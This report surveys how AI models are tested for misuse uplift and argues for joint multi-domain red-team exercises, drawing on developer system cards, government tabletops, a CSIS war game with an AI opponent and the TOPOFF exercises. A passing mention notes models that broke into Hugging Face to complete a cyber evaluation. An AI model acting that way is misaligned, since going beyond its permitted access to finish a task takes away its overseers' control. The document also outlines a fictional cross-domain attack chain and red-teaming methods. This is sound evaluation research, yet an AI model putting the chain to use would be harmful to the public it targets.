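# Joint multi-domain scenarios and red-team exercises for assessing AI systems

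## What would a joint multi-domain exercise find out about an AI system?

A joint multi-domain exercise brings specialists from several domains (fields of expertise such as biology, computer security, finance and public influence) into one attack scenario, and gives the players acting as attackers an AI system. The organisers want to learn whether the system helps those players carry the attack from one domain into the next. Such an exercise would combine two practices that developed separately. AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, mostly one domain at a time. Governments, armed forces and banks rehearse crises that cut across domains, but they mostly observe how the responders cope with a scripted attack.

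### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main ways of testing a model for misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

In an automated assessment, the model works alone, answering questions or completing tasks on a computer, and a program marks the results. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about laboratory troubleshooting. Developers can rerun such a test cheaply on every new model, but a high mark is hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on that test, compared with an average of 0.221 for expert virologists, according to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model. Yet none of the experts who worked with the model for that document rated it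 the equal of a world-leading specialist.

Those experts formed a red team, a group that acts or thinks as the attacker. They tried to get dangerous help out of the model and then graded its uplift, meaning how much the AI system improves an attacker's performance compared with other available resources. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could offer. The biologists gave a median of 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time and "fills gaps in adjacent domains". Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Grades from panels this small depend a good deal on who the members are.

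A human uplift trial replaces the expert's judgement with a comparison of how well two groups perform, one with the model and one without it. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with several language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search.

Developers also differ in what they try to conclude from such tests. The usual classification comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. In a relative capability assessment, a developer shows that a new model is no more capable than one it has already judged safe. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that attackers lack, and the developer checks whether the model supplies it. In a threat simulation assessment,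 participants work through a substantial part of a threat scenario from end to end, often with and without the model, and with harmless proxies in place of the dangerous steps.

A joint multi-domain exercise would be a threat simulation as the Frontier Model Forum defines it, since the definition doesn't limit the scenario to one domain. In a threat simulation, nobody has to guess beforehand which skill is the bottleneck, which is an advantage when assessing attacks across domains. The Forum regards threat simulation as the most direct measure of risk widely available. It also warns that setting up a rigorous trial removes obstacles real attackers would face, such as choosing a goal or finding a laboratory, and that such studies cost too much to run for every model.

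### Why each test stays inside one domain

In practice, developers confine tests to single domains early in the design process. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they first choose broad risk domains, then write threat scenarios with experts in each domain, and then build tests from those scenarios. The Forum also defines an evaluation as a structured test of capabilities "in a given domain".

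There are decent reasons for testing one domain at a time. A virologist can write a marking key for virology and tell a sound protocol from one that only looks sound, but nobody has the same authority to judge tasks that combine virology with, say, securities trading. Developers also organise many of their safeguards by domain, so they can use a result in one domain to identify which safeguard to strengthen.

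The newest results are still divided by domain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared in late September, gives separate judgements on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and simulated influence campaigns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the dangerous capabilities that testers should assess separately, from cyber to psychological manipulation. The attackers that developers imagine differ by domain too. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. In Google DeepMind's policy, the attacker with chemical or biological aims has low to medium resources, while the cyber attacker is a well-resourced state. Neither description covers a group with modest resources that needs some of both kinds of work.

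Some recent frameworks broaden testing without combining domains in a single task. *FUSE* (2026) offers a common protocol into which testers can plug modules for different domains, but running a biology module and then a cyber module produces two separate scores and doesn't test any task that requires both skills. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses longer exchanges instead of the usual single prompt, but they are all about fraud and cybercrime. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers both cyber offence and persuasion, but acknowledges that its scenarios cannot capture the full complexity of "sophisticated misuse pathways" or the cumulative effect of AI help over a long period.

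The closest thing to a joint test so far has been within biology. To test Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, and asked them to plan a catastrophic scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps when stress-tested. In a second exercise, six biologists each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours on defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did marginally better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work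 apart.

So a current model can apparently make up much of the difference between neighbouring specialisms. The evidence is thin, because there were only a handful of teams and all of them had the model, so Anthropic relied on graders' and participants' estimates of how the teams would have done without it. The Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that in November 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic scale up these human-run tests and bring in third parties. Even at a larger scale, though, the tests would involve moving from general microbiology to plant disease, which is a much smaller change of field than moving from biology to financial markets.

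### Attack chains and handoffs

An attack chain is the ordered series of steps that an attacker must complete. In computer security, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which Zhang summarises, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and defenders try to stop the intrusion at one of them. All seven stages belong to the cyber domain. A chain that spans several domains also contains handoffs, steps where someone must turn the results from one domain into something usable in the next.

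In a fictional case, a small group wants to discredit a national disease-monitoring service and profit from the damage. It has four tasks, each from a different domain: a network intrusion (cyber), false outbreak signals (biology, specifically epidemiology), a rumour campaign (influence) and a market bet (finance). Three handoffs connect the tasks.

| Handoff | What the earlier task produces | What the next task needs |
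|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to outbreak signals | Access to the service's systems | Data that an epidemiologist would believe |
| Outbreak signals to rumour campaign | A technical anomaly | A story that the public understands and repeats |
| Rumour campaign to market bet | A change in public mood | A forecast of how prices will react |

Each of the four tasks has specialists, and most have an existing AI test that comes close, but the handoffs between tasks have neither. A skilled intruder may not know what a real outbreak looks like in the data, an epidemiologist may not know what makes a rumour spread, and a novice lacks all of these skills. A joint exercise would therefore find out whether the AI system supplies the work of connecting the tasks that a single-domain specialist or a novice cannot do alone.

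Separate test scores in the four domains could mislead on this question in either direction. A model that scores high in all four might still lose track of the task when moving between them. The people who red-teamed Mythos 5 told Anthropic that it carried constraints over poorly in long sessions, and an attack chain would take a very long session. Conversely, a model with moderate scores might be enough for a group of competent specialists who lack only someone to translate between their fields. Because every step has to succeed, help at one weak handoff can change the odds that the whole chain succeeds.

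Handoffs are also likely to affect which errors get caught. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while other users carried them forward. The person receiving material at a handoff usually works outside the domain it came from. In the example, the intruder cannot tell that the outbreak data are absurd. An epidemiologist at the monitoring service might notice immediately or might be too busy to look, and finding out which would require an exercise with people on both sides.

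### Capability, attackers and defenders

That last possibility mixes three things that an exercise can test, and each needs its own measurement. The first is the AI system's capability, here whether the model can turn a technical anomaly into a believable story when a competent operator gets the best out of it. The second is the attackers' performance with the system, which depends on their skills and time as well as on the model. The organisers can judge this only by comparing them with similar attackers who don't have the system. The third is the defenders' response, in this case whether the monitoring service spots the false data and how it regains the public's trust.

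A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on the next. Some Anthropic science fellows who took part in red-teaming Mythos 5.1 found that they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that got useful answers, so an attacker without that knowledge may get little help from a capable model. *FUSE* distinguishes dangerous capability from realised harm for a similar reason, because harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. Even a capable team with a capable model may fail, for example if an official phones a hospital to check the numbers.

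An attack that fails is also weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on what a model could do. If a red team gets stuck at the second handoff, a different team, or the same team with another week, might still get through.

Most existing crisis exercises test only the defenders. In a briefing template from CISA (2020), the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, the players carry out or discuss their regular duties in a simulated emergency, following their current plans, policies and procedures. No player has to cause the emergency. If the script says that an AI system helped the attackers forge the outbreak data, the monitoring service will learn something about its readiness, but the exercise won't show whether the AI system could have done it.

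### The parts and types of exercise

Exercises of every kind share most of their parts. The scenario is the situation that unfolds, and the players are the people who act or decide within it. The organisers form a control cell, or white cell, which runs the scenario and decides outcomes. They also release injects, which are new information or events such as a strange laboratory report or a call from a journalist. In the United States the common model is the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). In HSEEP's template *Exercise Plan* (2020), simulators play outsiders, such as reporters or next of kin, following instructions in a master list of scenario events. Evaluators watch the players and document their performance against set standards. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which according to FEMA, the US emergency management agency, records strengths,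 areas for improvement and corrective actions.

In a conventional exercise on the fictional case, the monitoring service's staff would be the players and the false data would be an inject. A joint exercise on an AI system would need attackers among the players, some using the system and some working without it. The control cell would have to decide at each handoff whether the attackers had produced something usable in the next task. To score the exercise, the organisers would have to compare the results of different groups of attackers, whereas a conventional evaluator holds the staff to an agreed standard.

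FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* divides exercises into two families. The discussion-based family starts with seminars, which introduce plans and policies, and workshops, in which participants produce something such as a draft procedure. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss a simulated emergency without physically carrying anything out. The scenario stays fixed in the simplest tabletops, but in more advanced ones scripted messages change the situation and the players' decisions affect what follows. A game often sets two or more teams against each other. The organisers may decide the consequences of each move during the game, which allows free play, where the players' choices determine what happens next.

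The first type of operations-based exercise is the drill, which usually practises a single function in a single organisation. In a functional exercise, managers respond to events in real time, while the organisers usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations move real people and equipment. The commitment required rises with each type, and FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* puts seminars at the low end and full-scale exercises at the high end.

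AI developers use some of these terms more loosely. Anthropic describes its crop-disease study as a tabletop exercise, but the participants spent 16 hours producing a research plan for independent experts to grade, which is closer to a workshop. Of the types FEMA describes, only the game usually has opposing teams. The more elaborate types make the response more realistic, but not necessarily the attack. In a full-scale exercise on the monitoring service, for example, health officers might drive to actual clinics in response to outbreak figures that an organiser had entered the week before.

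## What have the AI exercises held so far tested?

Since 2024, US agencies, European governments and several research institutes have held exercises about crises involving AI. Most tested the defenders' response. The organisers decided in advance what the AI in the scenario could do, and the players, mainly officials, executives and scientific experts, discussed how to deal with it. Such exercises provide little evidence about what a real model can do. Two exercises described in 2026 go somewhat further. In one, an AI agent played the enemy, and in the other, mixed groups of experts planned how to misuse an imaginary AI tool.

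### Exercises with a scripted AI

In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government agencies and, by CyberScoop's count, 15 companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia discussing a simulated incident that involved an AI system. CISA official Clayton Romans said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that the group had looked at current threats and at how government and industry could share information about them. In a second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for handling such incidents. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* all concern sharing information and responding to incidents.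 Both exercises covered only the cyber domain and tested only the defenders.

The US Army used a similar format to consult industry. On 27 April 2026, 14 senior executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike spent half a day at the Pentagon. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a scenario in which an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks without pause, and the attacks adapt faster than human defenders can respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools would help, and the group also discussed policies that slow the Army's adoption of AI. The head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for reflection and improvement, none of them about a specific product. The Army hopes to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. This exercise,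 too, covered only cyber defence. The scenario assumed the attacking AI's speed, and since several of the companies sell defences against such attacks, their executives had little reason to question that assumption.

RAND, a US research institute, has repeated its exercises more than most, with hundreds of simulations according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail. Ten to sixteen players meet for two hours, without preparation, and usually act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players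 on a crisis and a facilitator leads them through the options. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and at the end the players review their first decisions. Notetakers record which questions the players argue about and which capabilities and plans they wish they had.

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. RAND ran the scenario four times, starting in spring 2025.

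The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If AI agents had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They didn't think the government could prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

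That finding about decision-making is useful and came up in all four runs, but the players were less representative of a real cabinet than the format suggests. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. The exercises did not measure uplift, because the AI had already helped to make the virus before the players' part began.

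RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, adapted the format for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, each with fifteen to twenty officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone can download, which makes any influence the government had over the first developer of little use.

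The officials spent part of the crisis debating whether it was a crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for declaring one. They also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Both are weaknesses in the defenders' response, and a government can fix them before a real attack. FDD (2026), a US think tank, describes an exercise in which NATO teams faced AI-enabled threats and coordination was the weak point.

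### What the players wanted to know about the AI

RAND's players repeatedly needed facts about the AI that the organisers had invented or left open. This was clearest in a scenario that RAND ran six times and reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company announces that it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support. The players could hardly decide what to do without knowing whether to believe the company.

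| Exercise | Domains played | What the players needed to know about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Cyber, physical infrastructure | What the AI agents wanted and how to analyse them quickly |
| Viral uplift | Biology, national security | Whether AI merely helps biological attackers or changes the threat entirely |
| European exercises | Cyber, industrial policy | How dangerous the model was, without relying on its developer's word |
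| Two Moonshots | Technology policy, national security | Whether claims about AGI were true |

Tests of real models could help answer most of these questions. The European officials asked for such tests when they called for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. So the exercises are decent evidence that governments need to know more about AI capabilities, but they can't provide that knowledge.

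Experts can at least give an opinion on what AI makes possible. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, held a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference. It had 14 participants, with backgrounds in AI, biotechnology, international security and public health (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). In the scenario, an extremist group poses as a biotechnology start-up and engineers a virus with AI design tools. The scenario covers 13 months in three moves. In the first, a suspicious outbreak reaches 13 countries. In the second, investigators identify the group and confirm that it used AI. By the third, more than 60 million people have died, and the players join an international commission that recommends ways to prevent another attack.

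The participants considered the scenario plausible and agreed that AI was lowering the scientific barriers to biological weapons. They disagreed about the remaining barriers, with some arguing that attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skills that AI couldn't supply. The group regarded the transition from a digital design to a physical product as a crucial point for security measures. This transition resembles a handoff, although both sides of it lie within biology. The fictional attackers had already made the transition before play began, so the exercise didn't test whether AI could get them through it.

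The Munich exercise's evidence about AI capability is the opinion of a small, well-qualified panel on a fictional scenario that NTI designed, and it predates today's models by almost two years. The exercise was more useful for comparing safeguards. Participants rated managed access, in which only verified users can reach the most powerful biological tools, as moderately to highly effective and feasible. They thought that screening built into the tools could also be effective, but were less sure that developers could make it work, and one said current versions "aren't very good". They also suggested monitoring supply chains, digital communications and financial transactions for signs of an attack. Their proposals for defence covered several domains, although the scenario was about biology and public health.

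### Why organisers script the AI

The organisers had good reasons for not using a real model. Girven, a co-author of the viral uplift report, describes the goal of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues expect AGI's effects to be large but hard to foresee, so they think the US government will probably make much of its policy in response to crises. It can still prepare by finding out in advance which information and plans it would lack. They think games suit problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter, and they kept the format short so that many different groups could play. Canada's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI also used scenarios to prepare, spending a full day on them in spring 2025 to lay a foundation for more detailed planning, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

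Using a real model could interfere with these aims. If the model failed at the attack in the first turn, the officials would have no crisis to discuss, and two hours of their time would be wasted, even though the organisers would have learned something about the model.

In a RAND (2024) study, red teams planned biological attacks with or without language models, and the models of that time made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were. Unlike the tabletops, this study measured attackers' performance. Experts at a workshop summarised in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* asked for more tests against misuse scenarios and for safe environments to try out AI tools on scenarios affecting health care or public infrastructure.

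### An AI agent as the opponent

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held a war game in which an AI system played China. Members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the US government. CSIS had trained the AI agent, called Red Kraken, on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) gives the topic as AI-enabled cyber threats, including the consequences if China obtained AI on a par with Anthropic's Mythos models. Reporters had to leave before play began, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), so the fullest public account of the moves is CSIS's own.

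CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game set in summer 2027, when a Chinese military exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan and US intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces need. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were credential targeting, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection, which means tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had placed three more tokens there than its opponent.

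In the first of three moves, the lawmakers spread their defences widely and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second, it attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and IT services that the lawmakers had left exposed. In the third, it targeted the data and workflows of AI-enabled logistics software. CSIS concluded that China could slow an American deployment by attacking selectively and corrupting the information used to make decisions, without doing much permanent damage.

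This game covered more domains than CISA's or the Army's exercises, since it combined cyber operations with transport, military strategy and influence. But the players did not need the results of an operation in one domain for an operation in another. Under the rule CSIS describes, the two sides contested each target separately, and an attack on a port did not depend on a successful misinformation campaign.

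The game did test one ability of an AI system, choosing where to attack. The rules determined the effects of the attacks by converting tokens into days of disruption. CSIS doesn't explain how a Mythos-level model would have changed the number of tokens or what they could be used for, although that was part of the announced topic. Its article includes better evidence of capability in a passing mention of models that broke into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to complete an OpenAI cyber evaluation.

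CSIS argues that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can imitate Beijing, and it wants Congress to fund more such games. The evidence that the agent imitated Beijing well is weak. CSIS ran one game and reports no comparison with a human expert playing China under the same rules. It also describes the agent's moves as responses to the lawmakers' choices. In an allocation game, a player can succeed that way by looking for thinly defended targets, without knowing much about Chinese strategy.

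An adaptive opponent still makes practice harder for the defenders, and it evidently impressed the players. Michael McCaul, the Texas congressman who led the lawmakers' participation, said afterwards that he wasn't sure the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents. He also considered Taiwan ill-prepared militarily and in cyber defence. Both remarks, reported in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), concern how governments prepare.

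### Mixed groups as attackers

Unlike these exercises, a pilot workshop on violet teaming asked people from different fields to plan an attack together. Violet teaming combines red-teaming with the search for defences and also considers the people and institutions that will use a technology. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) tried it on AI for disease-monitoring systems that look for any harmful organism instead of checking a fixed list.

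The organisers formed groups of four or five. Where possible, each included a researcher in disease monitoring, a technical specialist such as a virologist or computational biologist, someone with experience of government programmes or policy, and a security expert. The groups worked through three linked sessions, each with about an hour of discussion. In the first, they advised the US Department of Defense on which AI capability would most improve its monitoring. In the second, they played a well-resourced group planning to cause harm with a biological agent, and decided whether that capability was worth acquiring. In the third, they played government programme managers and planned how to introduce the capability despite the dangers they had found.

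The groups found that the capability they had proposed was of little use for helping attackers design more dangerous organisms, a fear that public debate often focused on at the time. Including it made an attack plan slower and more complicated than the alternatives. They saw more danger in cyberattacks that tampered with the monitoring system or its data to create false alarms, which could distract officials from a real attack or destroy trust in the system.

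This route runs from the cyber domain into biology and public health, much like the first handoff in the fictional case of the disease-monitoring service. The groups also found defences outside the software. One group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, the group revised a promising proposal after policy experts pointed out that it required legal powers the agency in the scenario didn't have.

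The workshop dealt with both attackers and defenders, but only in discussion. The AI capability was hypothetical, so the finding that it was of little use for designing organisms applies only to the tool the groups imagined, not to current models. The groups also did not have to show that they could produce a false alarm that an epidemiologist would believe. Batalis and colleagues do not present the workshop as a systematic evaluation, and they report no comparison group. A group made up only of security specialists might have thought of the false alarms just as quickly.

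The organisers left some details of the misuse scenario open. They observed that groups sometimes lost time deciding what to focus on, but that the most valuable ideas came out of these open discussions. Batalis and colleagues suggest tighter scenarios when organisers want to compare groups, as a test of uplift requires. Organisers of a joint exercise might therefore need an open workshop to find plausible handoffs and a more constrained exercise to test an AI system on them.

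Batalis and colleagues also observed that conversations sometimes wandered or stayed abstract because participants lacked shared basic knowledge of each other's fields, and they recommend an introductory session or fuller background material. In an exercise on AI uplift, a thorough briefing could make the AI system look less useful than it would be to real attackers, because explaining an unfamiliar field to a specialist is part of the help the system might provide at a handoff. If organisers gave the same short briefing to groups with and without the system, they could compare the groups fairly, but they would be measuring only the help that the AI adds to the briefing.

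## What can AI assessment take from TOPOFF and the National Level Exercises?

Between 2000 and 2007 the US government held four large exercises in which officials and emergency workers responded to simulated terrorist attacks with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The series was called Top Officials, or TOPOFF, and continues today as the National Level Exercises. People who assess AI systems can borrow two of its tools for running a complicated scenario, and its records show how specialists fail when they depend on each other's work. But they can't copy the basic design. TOPOFF's organisers fixed the attack in advance and watched how thousands of people responded. To find out what an AI system adds to an attack, organisers have to keep the target and its defences the same and compare different attackers.

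### Several attacks at once

TOPOFF grew out of a Senate committee's complaint in 1998 that few top officials had ever taken full part in an exercise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The committee asked for an exercise that would include everyone who would manage the consequences of a real attack. Each of the four exercises that followed combined attacks in different places.

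| Exercise | Simulated attacks | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000 (May 2000) | Plague in Denver; mustard gas in Portsmouth, New Hampshire | More than 6,500 |
| TOPOFF 2 (May 2003) | A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, in Seattle; plague in Chicago | 8,500 |
| TOPOFF 3 (April 2005) | Plague in New Jersey; mustard gas and an explosion in New London, Connecticut | More than 10,000 |
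| TOPOFF 4 (October 2007) | Dirty bombs in Portland, Oregon, in Phoenix and on Guam | More than 23,000 |

The first three participant numbers come from *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009), a review by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General. The last comes from The Black Vault, an archive of released government documents.

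TOPOFF 2000 was a no-notice exercise. A few "trusted agents" in the participating agencies helped plan it, and the other players had to react to events as they happened. The National Response Team, a group of 16 federal agencies that handle spills of hazardous substances, describes the exercise in its *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001). The fictional terrorists released the plague on a Wednesday, but the disease takes two or three days to appear, so active play began on Saturday, when patients filled Denver's hospitals. A van then exploded at the dock in Portsmouth. The organisers had planned a radiological attack near Washington as the exercise's third part, but senior managers split it off into a separate exercise late in the planning, which made both exercises less effective.

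For TOPOFF 2, by contrast, the organisers introduced the players to the scenario beforehand. The players first attended seminars on subjects such as bioterrorism and public information, then senior officials held a round-table discussion, and finally everyone took part in the full-scale exercise. The government's public summary, *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003), calls this a "building-block" approach and reports that participants at all levels found it enormously valuable.

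The building-block design suits training but measures performance poorly, because nobody can tell afterwards how the players would have done without the preparation. In real attacks, the attackers prepare, often for a long time, while the defenders usually get no warning. Organisers of an AI assessment could therefore give every group of attackers the same time to prepare, with or without the AI system, and keep the scenario secret from the defenders.

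In the published accounts of all four exercises, the main attacks ran in parallel. The plague in Chicago did not depend on the bomb in Seattle, so the fictional terrorists faced no handoff between attacks, much like the two sides in CSIS's war game. TOPOFF tested whether the government could handle two or three emergencies at once.

### The script and the fictional terrorists

The organisers controlled each exercise with a master scenario events list. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) defines it as a chronological list of messages and events, with each entry specifying what to introduce, when, by whom and to whom. TOPOFF 3 involved 27 federal, 30 state and 44 local agencies and 156 private organisations, so the controllers needed the list to keep the story consistent across locations. They delivered some of the listed messages and events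 through the Virtual News Network, a mock television channel that broadcast to the players for four to eight hours a day.

An AI assessment needs this list for fairness as well as order. If one group of attackers hears about a change at the target an hour before another group, a difference in their results may not come from the AI system.

Controllers working from the list are also tempted to keep the story moving when players get stuck. In TOPOFF 2000, the organisers expected word of the attack to reach the National Response Team's leaders. It did not, so the controllers prompted the notification. That was sensible in a training exercise, but in an AI assessment such prompting could hide a failed handoff. The control cell would therefore have to record every unplanned hint and mark the affected handoff as incomplete.

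The other tool worth copying is the Universal Adversary, the fictional opponent in TOPOFF 3. The organisers built a data set that imitated real terrorist networks, with dossiers that included names, photographs and driving licence numbers. On 4 March 2005, a month before the simulated attacks, they began feeding reports about this network to real intelligence analysts through the usual channels. The analysts had to use ambiguous and changing information to work out what the terrorists were planning.

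The planners told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General that the analysts had identified preventable acts during that month, and that nobody had mistaken the fictional intelligence for real intelligence. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the inspectors asked to attend a planning meeting of the intelligence group and its later debriefings but were not given access to either. The organisers had also deliberately played down prevention, and the attacks went ahead as planned on 4 April. In December 2005, the DHS *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2005) listed the Universal Adversary among the standard tools for prevention exercises, along with red-teaming and attack trees (diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal).

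A dossier of this kind would give AI assessment a much fuller threat model than the phrases about "low to medium resources" in developers' safety policies. It could state how many people the group has, what they studied, how much money they can spend and whom they can ask for help. Organisers could then recruit players who fit the description and give the teams with and without the AI system the same starting point.

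But the attackers in an AI assessment are live players, so the organisers should put most of their invented detail into the target. For the fictional disease-monitoring service, they would have to create staff, procedures, several years of ordinary outbreak data and previous statements to the press. The attackers would then have realistic material to analyse, and the assessors would know what a believable outbreak looks like in that data.

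### Failures between agencies

Many of TOPOFF's most useful findings concern the points where one group of specialists relied on another. After the simulated bomb in Seattle, federal, state and local agencies all measured radiation and sent their readings to different places. Other specialists ran plume models, which predict where the wind will carry radioactive material. The *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* summary notes that the models' value and limits were not widely understood. A prediction is useful in the first hours but less so once measurements arrive. Officials quoted in *Report Weak Response to Terror Drill* (2003) said that trouble locating the contamination left rescue teams uncertain for hours, even though local and federal officials had known the scenario in advance.

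The same problem had arisen in TOPOFF 2000. Decision-makers received several models and sources of scientific advice, some of which conflicted, and the National Response Team recommended that one person coordinate the science for the incident commander.

Legal declarations also caused confusion. In TOPOFF 2, Illinois asked the president to declare a major disaster, which would have brought the most federal help. The Stafford Act, which governs these declarations, does not specifically mention biological disasters, so the state received an emergency declaration instead. The health secretary also declared a public health emergency under a different law, and some officials became unsure which department could send which supplies. Two years later, in TOPOFF 3, federal officials did not understand what New Jersey's own declaration of emergency meant. The federal government also sent the state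 a mobile hospital with 10,000 beds, which New Jersey was not prepared to use.

Communications broke down under the volume of messages. The 64 hospitals in the Chicago part of TOPOFF 2 relied on telephones and faxes. Calls overwhelmed the phone system in at least one place, where three amateur radio operators had to keep the connection going. Sending a fax to many recipients could take two hours. Staff copied information onto a form by hand and faxed it to a collection point, where other staff added up the figures by hand and typed the totals into a computer, and each step could introduce an error.

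The people involved in these handoffs were mostly competent in their own fields, so TOPOFF supports the idea that a chain can fail between capable specialists. But they were defenders, and TOPOFF is weaker evidence that attackers would fail in the same places, since a small group in one room doesn't need to send faxes or wait for a presidential declaration. An AI system could perhaps explain a plume model to a fire chief, but it couldn't change the legal limits set by the Stafford Act. When a handoff fails in a joint exercise, assessors should therefore record whether the players lacked knowledge, a way to communicate or permission to act. Only the first kind of failure is much use for judging how far an AI system could help.

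### Artificial conditions

The after-action reports describe what was unrealistic. Many responders in Seattle already knew that the bomb was radiological, so they could take precautions that might not have occurred to them in a real explosion. TOPOFF 2 also ended too early, before hospitals faced the worst of the epidemic. When play stopped, much less than half of the infected population had come to the attention of the medical system, and hospitals were already short of staff and isolation rooms.

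Other distortions came from a wish to involve everyone. In TOPOFF 3, large federal teams arrived sooner than they would have in reality, and joint field offices that would normally have taken six or seven days to open did so immediately. State planners said the scenario's reason for bringing in the Department of Defense was artificial, because the law required the states to exhaust their own resources first and the attacks would not have done that.

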